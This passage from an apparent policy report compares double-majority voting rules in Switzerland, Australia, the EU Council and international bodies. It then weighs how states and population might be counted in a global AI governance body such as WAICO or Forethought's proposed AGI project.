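| 1973 | Education | 52.8% | 10.5 to 11.5 |
| 1975 | Economic policy | 52.8% | 11 to 11 |
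| 1983 | Energy | 50.9% | 11 to 12 |
| 1994 | Support for culture | 51.0% | 11 to 12 |
| 1994 | Easier naturalisation | 52.8% | 10 to 13 |
| 2013 | Family policy | 54.3% | 10 to 13 |
| 2020 | Responsible business | 50.7% | 8.5 to 14.5 |

A majority of cantons has also backed four proposals that most voters rejected, on proportional representation (1910), civil defence (1957), asylum (2002) and the taxation of married couples (2016). The cantonal count did not change these results, because a second count can block a proposal that most voters support but cannot pass one that they reject.

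More than 400 proposals needed both majorities during this period, so the cantons changed the result in about 2% of cases. But voters rejected many of the others anyway. Of the roughly 210 that most voters approved, the cantons stopped about 5%.

Nine of the ten vetoes date from 1955 or later. The Swiss have voted on more proposals since then, and the population gap between large and small cantons has grown. In the cantonal count, a voter in Appenzell Innerrhoden now has about 40 times the weight of a voter in Zurich. According to Année Politique Suisse's *Ausgewählte Beiträge der Schweizer Politik*, the two vetoes of June 1994 revived a debate among political scientists about whether the rule was democratically justified. A parliamentary initiative that year proposed weighting the cantons' votes by population, a change that would have needed the consent of a majority of cantons.

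Parliament had proposed eight of the ten amendments, and the other two, from 1955 and 2020, were popular initiatives. The Council of States had therefore approved the eight before they failed in the cantonal count. Because its seats follow the same weights as that count, the eight failures are further evidence that its members do not simply pass on their cantons' views.

### The vote of 2020

The Responsible Business Initiative would have made companies based in Switzerland liable for human rights abuses and environmental damage by firms they controlled abroad. On 29 November 2020, 1,299,173 people voted for it and 1,261,673 against, a majority of 37,500. Zurich, Bern, Fribourg, Ticino, Vaud, Neuchâtel, Geneva and Jura each counted as one cantonal vote in favour, and Basel-Stadt counted as half a vote. These nine cantons had about 57% of the electorate but only 37% of the cantonal votes,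 and the initiative fell 3.5 votes short of the cantonal majority it also needed.

Parliament had prepared a milder law that would take effect if the initiative failed. It required large companies to report on their social and environmental impact, and some companies to check their supply chains for child labour and minerals from conflict zones, but it created no new liability. The cantons therefore decided which of two new policies Switzerland adopted.

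In theory, a far smaller minority could block an amendment. It would need majorities only in the cantons with the fewest voters per cantonal vote, counted from the lowest up until they hold 11.5 votes. On 2020 figures, these cantons run from Appenzell Innerrhoden, Glarus and Uri up to Thurgau, with Basel-Stadt supplying the last half vote. Together they have about 18% of the electorate, so a bare majority in each is about 9% of the electorate, assuming equal turnout.

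But the other 91% of voters would all have to vote yes, including nearly half of those in the blocking cantons. Opinion is never divided so neatly in practice, and the smallest minority that has blocked an amendment was the 44.6% who voted no in 1970.

### The agreements with the EU

Swiss politicians spent much of 2026 arguing about whether Bilaterals III, a new package of agreements with the European Union (EU), should need a majority of cantons. The package would update Switzerland's access to the EU's single market and set rules for adopting new EU law and settling disputes. The Federal Council, Switzerland's government, wants an optional referendum, which citizens can demand by collecting signatures. A simple majority of voters decides the result.

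In June, a committee of the Council of States voted 7 to 6 to write approval of the agreements into the constitution, La Télé's *Accords Suisse-UE* (2026) reported. Like any constitutional amendment, this would require a majority of cantons. The committee also wanted to remove doubts about whether wider free movement of people was compatible with a constitutional article on controlling immigration.

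The Federal Council restated its objections in August in *‘Constitutional amendment concerning Bilaterals III’ parliamentary initiative* (2026). It argued that the constitution already provides for an optional referendum on such treaties, that earlier packages had followed this procedure, and that an amendment would set a precedent. It added that 15 of the 26 cantons had favoured the optional referendum, which gives the cantons no veto, when consulted.

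At the end of September the Council of States backed both a constitutional amendment and a separate provision in the legislation, either of which would require a majority of cantons, according to Le News' *Switzerland’s upper house puts its stamp on the EU deal* (2026). In November a National Council committee also supported requiring a majority of both voters and cantons, according to Meier's *Nationalratskommission will Volks- und Ständemehr für Bilaterale III* (2026). On 7 December the full National Council agreed by 120 votes to 70 to debate the central part of the package in detail, according to Südostschweiz's *Nationalrat will neue Verträge mit EU im Detail beraten*. It had not yet decided on the type of referendum.

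The choice could determine whether the agreements pass. Rafi (2026), in *59-Prozent-Schock für die Euroturbos*, described an unpublished analysis by the business federation Economiesuisse, which estimated that winning a majority of cantons would take 59% of voters. Kleinschmidt (2026), in *Neue Zahlen zu den Bilateralen III*, gave a figure of nearly 58%. Both figures are above the 55.4% that was not enough in 1970, but Economiesuisse supports the agreements and so has a reason to stress how high the threshold is.

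They are still plausible, because the cantons disagree unusually sharply about Europe. In 1992 the government held a vote on joining the European Economic Area, which extends the EU's single market to some non-members. The proposal needed both majorities, but won only 49.7% of voters and seven of the 23 cantonal votes.

### Australia's harder test

An amendment to the Australian constitution needs a majority of all voters and a majority in at least four of the six states. Voters in the territories count only towards the national total. By October 2023, when they rejected an Indigenous advisory body called the Voice, Australians had voted on 45 proposed amendments and passed eight. Five others won the national vote but failed because they did not win majorities in four states.

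| Year | Proposal | Voters in favour | States in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1937 | Federal power over aviation | 53.6% | 2 |
| 1946 | Marketing of farm products | 50.6% | 3 |
| 1946 | Terms of industrial employment | 50.3% | 3 |
| 1977 | Elections to both chambers on the same day | 62.2% | 3 |
| 1984 | Elections to both chambers on the same day | 50.6% | 2 |

Australia's requirement for a majority of states has stopped five of the 13 proposals that most voters supported, a much higher proportion than in Switzerland. But it is not the main reason why Australians rarely change their constitution, because the other 32 failed proposals lacked a majority of voters as well as a majority of states. No proposal has won the required four states but lost the national vote.

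| | Switzerland, 1848–2020 | Australia, 1906–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals that won the national vote | About 210 | 13 |
| Stopped by the units alone | 10 | 5 |
| Share stopped | About 5% | 38% |
| Highest yes vote that was not enough | 55.4% | 62.2% |
| Smallest share of voters that could block | About 9% | About 10% |

The theoretical minimum is a poor guide to how a rule works, as the last row shows. Western Australia, South Australia and Tasmania together have about a fifth of Australia's voters, so bare majorities in these three states could block an amendment with about 10% of the national vote. The Swiss figure is almost the same, but Australia's states have vetoed a far larger share of popular proposals than the Swiss cantons have.

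Part of the difference comes from the treatment of ties. An Australian proposal needs four of the six states, or two thirds, whereas a Swiss proposal needs just over half of the cantonal votes. Three of the five Australian proposals won three states each and would have passed if half the states had been enough. In Switzerland, only the 1975 proposal ended in a tie. If ties had counted as passing, the Australian rate would still be 2 out of 13, or 15%, but with so few cases the remaining gap could be chance.

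The 1977 proposal had by far the broadest support of any that failed this way. It would have required governments to hold Senate and House of Representatives elections on the same day, and many voters in the smaller states saw it as a threat to the Senate's independence. Only 34% of Tasmanians voted for it, but 48.5% of voters in Western Australia did, and a small shift there would have changed the constitution.

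### Governments counted twice in the EU

International bodies can apply the same method to governments instead of voters. In the Council of the EU, ministers from the 27 member states vote on laws, usually by qualified majority. Article 16 of the Treaty on European Union defines this as at least 55% of the states, which means 15, together representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Abstaining has the same effect as voting no.

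At least four states must oppose a law to block it on population, so three large states cannot block it alone. The required share of states rises to 72% if the proposal does not come from the European Commission, which drafts most EU laws, or from the EU's foreign policy chief. Tax and most foreign policy decisions require unanimity.

The five largest states have about 66% of the population, but they need ten more states to pass a law. The 13 smallest have only about a tenth of the population, but together they can block a law that the other 14 support.

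In practice such a split between large and small states is unlikely, and the population threshold is usually harder to meet. If each government voted by tossing a coin, fifteen or more states would vote yes about 35% of the time, but the states voting yes would represent at least 65% of the population much less often. About 22% of proposals would meet only the state threshold, and about 5% would meet only the population threshold. Governments do not vote at random, but this calculation shows the effect of the thresholds themselves.

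Well-known close votes fit this pattern. In June 2024, 20 states with 66.07% of the population approved the Nature Restoration Law, which sets targets for repairing damaged habitats. Austria has about 2% of the population, so the law would have failed if the Austrian minister had voted no, even with 19 states in favour. In January 2026, 21 states approved a trade agreement with the South American bloc Mercosur after Italy dropped its earlier resistance. Without Italy, the 20 other states in favour would have had only about 56% of the population.

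Since these thresholds took effect in 2014, there has been no prominent case of a law failing only because too few states supported it. But such a case could easily be absent from the voting record, because governments negotiate until they expect a qualified majority and adopt most laws without a single vote against. If 13 small states objected to a draft, the Council's chair would probably change it or postpone the vote.

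### Donors, recipients and miners

The Global Environment Facility (GEF), a fund that pays for environmental projects in poorer countries, counts money instead of people. Its Council has 32 members, most of whom represent groups of countries. Under the GEF's founding instrument, the Council must seek consensus. If that fails, any member can call for a formal vote, which requires a "double weighted majority". The countries in favor must make up 60% of all participants and have provided 60% of all contributions.

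With 186 participating countries, a decision needs the support of 112. Any 75 countries can block it, however little they have paid, and so can a handful of large donors with just over 40% of the contributions. The rule was a compromise between the United Nations' equal votes and the World Bank's votes based on money. The Council has rarely, if ever, held a formal vote, so there is no record of defeats by which to judge either threshold.

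The International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining of the seabed beyond national waters, protects particular interests instead of states in general. Its Council has 36 members. Under a 1994 agreement on how to apply the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, they form the following chambers when they vote:

- four large consumers or importers of the minerals found on the seabed
- four of the largest investors in seabed mining
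- four major exporters of the same minerals from mines on land
- the developing countries among the remaining 24 members

If the Council cannot reach consensus, most substantive decisions need two thirds of the members voting, and a majority in any chamber can block them. An evenly split chamber therefore cannot block a decision, but three of the four investors can stop something that the other 33 members want. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), a self-described rough research note, presents the system as requiring all four blocs to vote in favour, which is stricter than the agreement's rule.

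The chambers make most new decisions harder, but for applications to explore or mine the seabed they make rejection harder, because the agreement makes approval the default once the Authority's expert commission has recommended it. The Council must then approve the application unless two thirds of the members voting, including a majority in every chamber, decide to reject it. If the Council does nothing, the application normally succeeds after 60 days. Two of the four investors can save an application by voting against its rejection, because the other two are not a majority of their chamber.

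The chambers matter less for the Authority's most important rules. The Council can adopt mining regulations, including rules on sharing the proceeds, only by consensus, meaning that no member formally objects. A single member state can therefore hold them up without support from others in its chamber.

### Why the unit count rarely decides

A low veto rate could mean that the unit count is weak, or that people design proposals to satisfy both counts, as governments do when they expect a second chamber to reject a bill. A simpler explanation for much of the Swiss record is that opinion in different cantons tends to rise and fall together, so a proposal that wins 65% of voters will normally win most cantons too, even if nobody tailored it to them. The cantons can usually change the result only if the national vote is close. All ten Swiss vetoes and four of the five Australian ones involved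 proposals with less than 56% support.

Comparing Swiss initiatives with parliament's own proposals gives a rough test of whether anticipating a cantonal veto makes vetoes rarer. Parliament can consult the cantons and water down an amendment before the vote. The organisers of an initiative cannot change its text once they start collecting signatures, and some care more about publicity than about winning. If anticipation does make vetoes rarer, then among measures that win a majority of voters, the cantons should block a larger share of initiatives than of parliament's proposals.

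The cantons have blocked initiatives slightly more often than parliament's proposals. By 2020, voters had approved 24 initiatives and the cantons had stopped two of them, or 8%. The rate for parliament's proposals was about 4%. The difference is in the expected direction, but one initiative more or less would change it considerably. Parliament also misjudged the cantons eight times, so it is far from perfect at anticipating their votes.

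The quarrel over the EU agreements is better evidence that the cantonal count matters more than its 5% veto rate suggests. Politicians would have little reason to fight over the type of referendum if they thought a majority of voters would bring a majority of cantons with it. If parliament settles on an optional referendum, which requires only a majority of voters, and 56% approve the agreements, they will take effect and no cantonal veto will be recorded. If parliament requires both majorities, the government may have to make concessions to the smaller cantons before the vote, and no veto will be recorded if the agreements then pass.

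## Which design would suit a global AI body

A global AI body could hold one vote of governments and count it in two ways, by population and by state, as the EU's Council does. Its founders would then have to decide what happens when governments representing most people support a proposal but most governments oppose it.

Two tests help compare the possible rules. Under the influence test, the count of states must change some outcomes, since otherwise small states gain nothing from it. Under the blocking test, a coalition representing a tiny share of humanity must not be able to stop everything. The limit used below for "tiny" is a tenth, which is a matter of judgment.

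### How few people live in most states

The United Nations has 193 member states, so 97 make a majority. The shares below are this report's own calculations from the United Nations estimates for mid-2023 in the 2024 revision of *World Population Prospects*.

| Group of member states | Share of humanity |
|---|---|
| 97 smallest (a majority of states) | 3.4% |
| 129 smallest (two thirds of states) | 8.7% |
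| 145 smallest (three quarters of states) | 13.7% |
| 7 largest | 51.6% |
| 17 largest | 66.7% |

The 97 smallest states range from Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, to Israel, with 9.3 million. Together they have about 278 million people, slightly fewer than Indonesia. The seven largest are India, China, the United States, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil. The 17 largest exceed two thirds of the population by about three million people, so a revised estimate could easily change the number of states needed to 16 or 18.

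If every state had one vote, a resident of Tuvalu would have about 146,000 times the weight of a resident of India. No federation discussed so far is this unequal. Even in Switzerland, a voter in the smallest canton has only about 40 times the weight of one in Zurich. Giving each member an equal vote could therefore be indefensible in a global body, even if it is tolerable in Switzerland.

### Five rules for the states' count

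Suppose every proposal must first win the support of governments representing more than half of humanity. The founders could then give the states' count any of five powers:

1. An absolute veto on everything, so that every proposal also needs a majority of states.
2. The same veto, but only on a short list of subjects.
3. A suspensive veto, which governments representing two thirds of humanity can override.
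4. A block that takes effect only if two thirds of all states object.
5. Advice, which the population majority can ignore.

The next table shows the results of the two tests. The middle column gives the smallest share of humanity whose governments could block a proposal in the states' count after it had won the population count. The last column estimates how often such a block would occur if every government voted by tossing a coin.

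| Power of the states' count | Smallest share that can block | Popular proposals stopped in random voting |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute veto on everything | 3.4% | About 40% |
| Absolute veto on listed subjects | 3.4% on the list, none elsewhere | About 40% on the list, none elsewhere |
| Suspensive veto with a two-thirds override | One third | About 30% |
| Block by two thirds of states | 8.7% | Almost none |
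| Advice | None | None |

The last column shows only the effect of the counting rule, leaving out alliances and interests. Governments do not vote at random, and small states would often be on different sides.

An absolute veto on everything easily passes the influence test but clearly fails the blocking test, because the 97 smallest states could stop a proposal that all the others supported. Those 97 are unlikely ever to unite against the rest, since Israel, Laos and Tuvalu have little in common, but they could block a proposal without all feeling strongly about it. If 80 states objected to a safety rule for their own reasons, another 17 could sell them the votes needed to block it.

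Advice has the opposite fault. It may persuade, but it gives a small state nothing to bargain with.

Letting two thirds of states block a decision does badly on both tests. The 129 smallest states would be enough to block, yet they have only 8.7% of humanity, just under the limit of a tenth. Requiring three quarters would raise the figure to 13.7%, but 145 states would then have to object. In random voting, even 129 states would almost never object together. The block would matter mainly if a few very populous states combined against nearly all the others. Small states may well want protection against that, but they would have little influence the rest of the time.

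The suspensive veto passes both tests. If a majority of states objected, the proposal would fail unless governments representing two thirds of humanity insisted on it. Blocking a proposal for good would therefore, in effect, require a majority of states that together represent more than a third of humanity.

The founders could adjust that minimum. With a four-fifths override threshold, a majority of states could block a proposal if governments representing just over a fifth of humanity refused to override them. An override would then need the support of at least 36 states, compared with 17 under the two-thirds rule.

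Small states would still depend on large ones, as they did under the override in the invented federation. The 97 smallest cannot sustain a veto on their own under either threshold. India and China together have 35% of the world's population, enough to prevent any two-thirds override, so they would be the most valuable allies for a group of small states.

### What belongs on a short list

An absolute veto limited to certain subjects literally passes the blocking test, because 3.4% of humanity could block some decisions but not all. Whether it passes in substance depends on which subjects the veto covers. If they included the safety rules for the most capable AI systems, the 97 smallest states could block the decisions the body existed to make.

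The case for an absolute veto is strongest for decisions that change the terms on which states joined, such as amendments to the voting rules, compulsory contributions and the expulsion of members. A state that agreed to a two-thirds override could reasonably feel cheated if the same two thirds could later abolish its vote. Safety rules affect people in large and small states alike, so a suspensive veto suits them better.

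The founders would also have to decide what happens when a proposal fails. If AI companies may do whatever the body has not forbidden, 97 votes could block a safety rule and leave companies free to act. If companies need the body's permission to release a system, the same 97 votes could keep it off the market. The International Seabed Authority's rules on mining applications show that treaty drafters can choose this default separately from the majority required for a decision.

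Delay could also matter more than it does in a parliament. A British government that waits a year for a bill usually gets the same bill. Delaying an AI system's release by a few months might give testers time to find a dangerous fault, or give a rival outside the body time to release its own system. So the time limit on a suspensive veto should depend on the decision, perhaps short for an emergency measure and longer for a permanent rule.

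### The World AI Cooperation Organization

On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found a global AI body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation. China had proposed WAICO a year before the signing and will host its headquarters.

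China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November (Xinhua, *China passes law against cross-border corruption*, 2026). Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesman said that China was the first country to ratify it, that the organisation had 38 founding members, and that China would keep working to bring it into operation (曹 and 孙, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, 2026).

SESEC, a European project that follows standards policy in China, outlines WAICO's structure in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. A single Council makes the decisions, with no second chamber, and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council can also set up subsidiary bodies and admit observers. Neither SESEC's summary nor the ministry's statement gives the Council's voting rule, which matters a great deal with this membership.

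SESEC lists 37 members, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Brazil, Ethiopia and South Africa. The United States, India, Japan and every EU country are not on the list. SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the members account for nearly half of the world's territory and population, but on the UN figures they have about 41% of the population. The possible rules would distribute power among these 37 members very differently.

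| Voting rule | Who could decide or block |
|---|---|
| One vote each, simple majority | The 19 smallest members, with 6% of the members' population, could pass a decision |
| Votes by population, simple majority | China, with 43%, could pass a decision with Indonesia alone |
| Consensus | Any member could block, including Dominica, with about 67,000 people |

A suspensive veto with a two-thirds override would work differently here than in a body with 193 members. China has more than a third of the members' population, so no override could succeed without it. A majority of the other members could block something China wanted, and China could not override them alone. But if a majority of members blocked something China disliked, the remaining members could not override them without China's support. A rule that passes the tests in one organisation can therefore favour a single state in another,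 so founders who do not know who will join should be careful about copying thresholds.

The voting rule may matter less while WAICO mainly pursues the priorities SESEC describes: training people, matching AI suppliers with countries that need AI, and supporting the UN's work. A member outvoted on a training programme loses little. SESEC also raises the question of whether WAICO will lead its members to adopt Chinese standards in practice. They could do so without any vote, simply because China supplies the technology.

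### The case for sovereign equality

Sovereign equality is the principle that states have the same legal standing whatever their size. Jianyun Huang, an international law specialist at Sun Yat-sen University, applies it to AI in Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026). Huang proposes an organisation with the same name as the one founded in Shanghai, but stronger. It would set binding safety standards for civilian AI, check compliance and run a shared pool of computing power.

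Huang argues that equal votes in the full assembly would give poorer countries leverage and keep technologically advanced ones from dominating. AI systems affect people in countries that had no say in building them, and a small country may have no other way to influence developers. Diplomats are also familiar with equal votes from the UN General Assembly. And a government that must accept binding inspections can reasonably ask for the same vote as every other member.

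Giving states equal representation gives each person in a small state far more weight than each person in a large one. Huang's main model for binding safeguards is the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites, but he concedes that it often reaches deadlock because its members want different things. To address this, he proposes starting with a general treaty and adding protocols as agreement grows. Specialised bodies, such as one to evaluate the most advanced AI systems, would have their own voting rules.

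Like the short list of subjects, that remedy lets the voting rule vary with the decision. It would reduce deadlock by requiring less of states at the start, but it could leave the hardest questions to protocols that the most important countries never sign.

Equal votes may even help a rich state to dominate, because small states' votes are cheap to buy. Paying $100 to every resident of the 97 smallest states would cost about $28 billion, compared with $144 billion for India alone. A government or company that wanted to stop a rule could offer much less, perhaps a data centre or cheap access to a model. A population minimum on the states' veto makes this harder, because the buyer would also need the support of some populous countries.

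### The case for weighting

A global body can also base votes on money or technical capacity. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, proposes a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. Forethought calls the plan "Intelsat for AGI", after the international consortium formed in 1964 to run communications satellites. It says the plan is unfinished and probably wrong in many details.

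The nine founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four make equipment or parts that advanced chips depend on. Each country's votes would be based on its ownership share in the project.

| Holder | Equity | Share of humanity |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | 4.2% |
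| Eight other founders together | 15% | 5.2% |
| Reserved for countries that follow the project's rules | 10% | Depends on who complies |
| For sale to other countries, companies and individuals | 23% | Depends on who buys |

Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. Major decisions include releasing a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), deploying a model and setting alignment targets (the aims and values developers train an AI system to follow).

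A major decision needs the support of two thirds of the nine founders, which is six, so any four can block it. The four least populous founders are New Zealand, the Netherlands, Australia and Canada, which together have 1.1% of the world's population. The United States can block a major decision alone, because everyone else together has at most 48% of the votes.

Six founders would not always have two thirds of the votes. If the eight smaller founders each held just under 2%, the United States and five of them would have about 61% and would need another 5 or 6 points from elsewhere. But the United States could also reach two thirds by winning over countries outside the founding group and ignoring its eight partners. The founders' count would prevent this, so it passes the influence test.

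The founders' count may be the only real check, because companies can buy equity but cannot vote. Suppose companies bought the whole 23% on sale. If the two-thirds threshold applied only to votes that countries could cast, the United States would have 52 out of 77, or 67.5%, enough to meet it alone. The draft treaty in Forethought's appendix leaves out the founders' count and requires only two thirds of the vote share, so in that situation the United States could set the alignment targets without allies. To provide the protection described in the main proposal, drafters would have to add the founders' count to the treaty and define the total from which the two thirds is calculated.

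Forethought proposes physical controls to help enforce the votes. Half the project's computing power would be outside the United States. The leaders of all the founding countries would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. If the technology allowed it, each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights, and unlocking them would take two thirds of the founders. A country that lost a vote could then act against a partner that ignored the result. But if one government could use a switch alone, it would have a stronger veto than the voting rule gives it.

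The argument for these weights is mostly about feasibility. Forethought thinks the likely alternative is that the United States develops AGI without partners, through either its government or private companies. The weights let the United States decide ordinary matters in exchange for limits on the most important ones. Fewer decision-makers can also act faster. Forethought admits that the founding group is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population".

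The plan fails the blocking test because the United States, with 4% of humanity, can stop everything. A defender could reasonably answer that the United States can already refuse to cooperate, so its votes give it no new power to block. That is a weaker defence of letting the United States pass ordinary decisions alone, because membership would commit other countries to rules they could not change, such as a ban on training large models without the project's approval.

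Voting weights that match the balance of power at the founding may also stay in place after that balance changes. Forethought's draft calls its arrangement interim and requires a permanent one within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. But amending the treaty is a major decision, so the United States could block any replacement that reduced its share. By then, AGI might also have made the United States much harder to bargain with.

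### The case for counting people

At the launch of WAICO, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that all humanity must shape AI and that "Every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The first idea supports counting people equally, so that a person in Bangladesh has as much say as a person in Luxembourg. Giving each state an equal vote, as the second suggests, gives the person in Luxembourg more than 250 times as much weight.

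Basing influence on population also keeps it from depending on wealth. Nigeria has far more people than Germany, and AI will affect its workers and schoolchildren even if Nigeria never trains an advanced model. Money and computing power measure a country's ability to build AI, not how many of its people AI will affect.

The problem with weighting votes by population is that governments would cast them. China's government would vote on behalf of 1.4 billion people who cannot remove it in an election. Indians can vote their government out, but its delegate would still cast 1.4 billion votes as a block, including those of people who had supported the opposition. India and China together have 35% of the world's population, so they would need allies with only another 15% to pass anything. An elected world assembly with seats allocated by population could divide each country's votes between parties,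 but many governments do not allow free elections at home and would be unlikely to allow them for a world assembly.

So the population count is a rough measure of people's interests, useful mainly for telling a broad coalition from a narrow one. It works well enough for an override, which needs support from many different kinds of government. It is a worse basis for decisions by simple population majority with no states' count, which could let seven governments rule the other 186.

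A body that combines counts can use ones other than people and states. The Global Environment Facility combines states with money, and Forethought reserves 5% of its equity to divide equally among compliant countries and another 5% to divide by population. But each extra count that a proposal must win gives another group the power to block it. A body that required majorities of states, people and computing power would reflect several ideas of fairness, but it might never adopt a rule.

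### How far the national evidence carries over

The arithmetic of blocking applies fully to a global AI body because it depends only on who has how many votes. The logic of the gridlock interval also applies fully if delegates know what they want and can predict how others will vote. The evidence on how legislators behave transfers less well.

National parties unite members from different regions in most second chambers, but no world parties exist to do the same for delegates from different countries. Delegates to a global body would follow instructions from their governments, which makes Germany's Bundesrat and the EU's Council closer comparisons than the US or Swiss chambers. Even in the Bundesrat, federal parties influence how states vote. Without such parties, a global vote counted by country would probably reflect countries' interests more faithfully than national second chambers reflect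 those of their regions, and would disagree more often with a vote counted by population.

Alliances could influence votes somewhat as parties do, though. A government that depends on a larger one for loans, weapons or computing power may vote as the larger one wishes, much as Russia's Federation Council came to follow the president. A secret ballot would make such pressure harder to apply, but it would also prevent citizens from knowing how their government voted.

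The Swiss veto rate of about 5% is a poor guide to how often a count of states would change the result in a global body, because Swiss voters share a government, an economy and much of their news. Governments at very different levels of wealth and technology have less reason to vote alike on AI, so the random-voting figures of 30% to 40% may be no less accurate than 5%, though nobody has the voting record needed to check.

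There is no world electorate either. The same governments would vote in both counts, so neither count could claim to represent voters better than the other, as the Commons can claim over the Lords. Delegates would have little reason to be embarrassed to use a states' veto, so founders should expect them to use whatever power the treaty grants.

The most serious difference from a national legislature is that countries can stay out of a global AI body. An American state that loses a vote in the Senate remains bound by federal law, but a country with a large share of the world's computing power can decline to join, or leave when it loses.

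Suppose the body sets limits on AI training on the same 0 to 100 scale used for pollution. A country with a lot of computing power favours a limit of 20. It could have that limit outside the body, but it would lose access to markets and equipment, a loss it considers as bad as a limit 25 points from the one it favours. It will therefore stay in for any limit up to 45. If a states' veto kept the limit at 60, the country would leave, and the limit would then apply mostly to countries with little computing power to restrict.

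The power to leave works like a veto that no voting rule can override, and it is the best argument for giving such countries extra votes. But the founders could instead penalize leaving. If exclusion left the country 40 points worse off, it would stay even at 60. Forethought would exclude countries that broke the project's rules from all AI-related trade. It also suggests that the countries supplying chips and chip-making machines could threaten to withhold them from the United States if it refused to join, although it concedes many such threats look unlikely at present.

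Whether these threats would work depends on who else joins. If the Netherlands withheld chip-making machines but Japan kept supplying its own equipment, the pressure would be weaker and the Netherlands would bear more of the burden. Suppliers that agreed in advance to act together could therefore gain more influence over a large AI power than extra votes would give them, even with only one vote each in the body.
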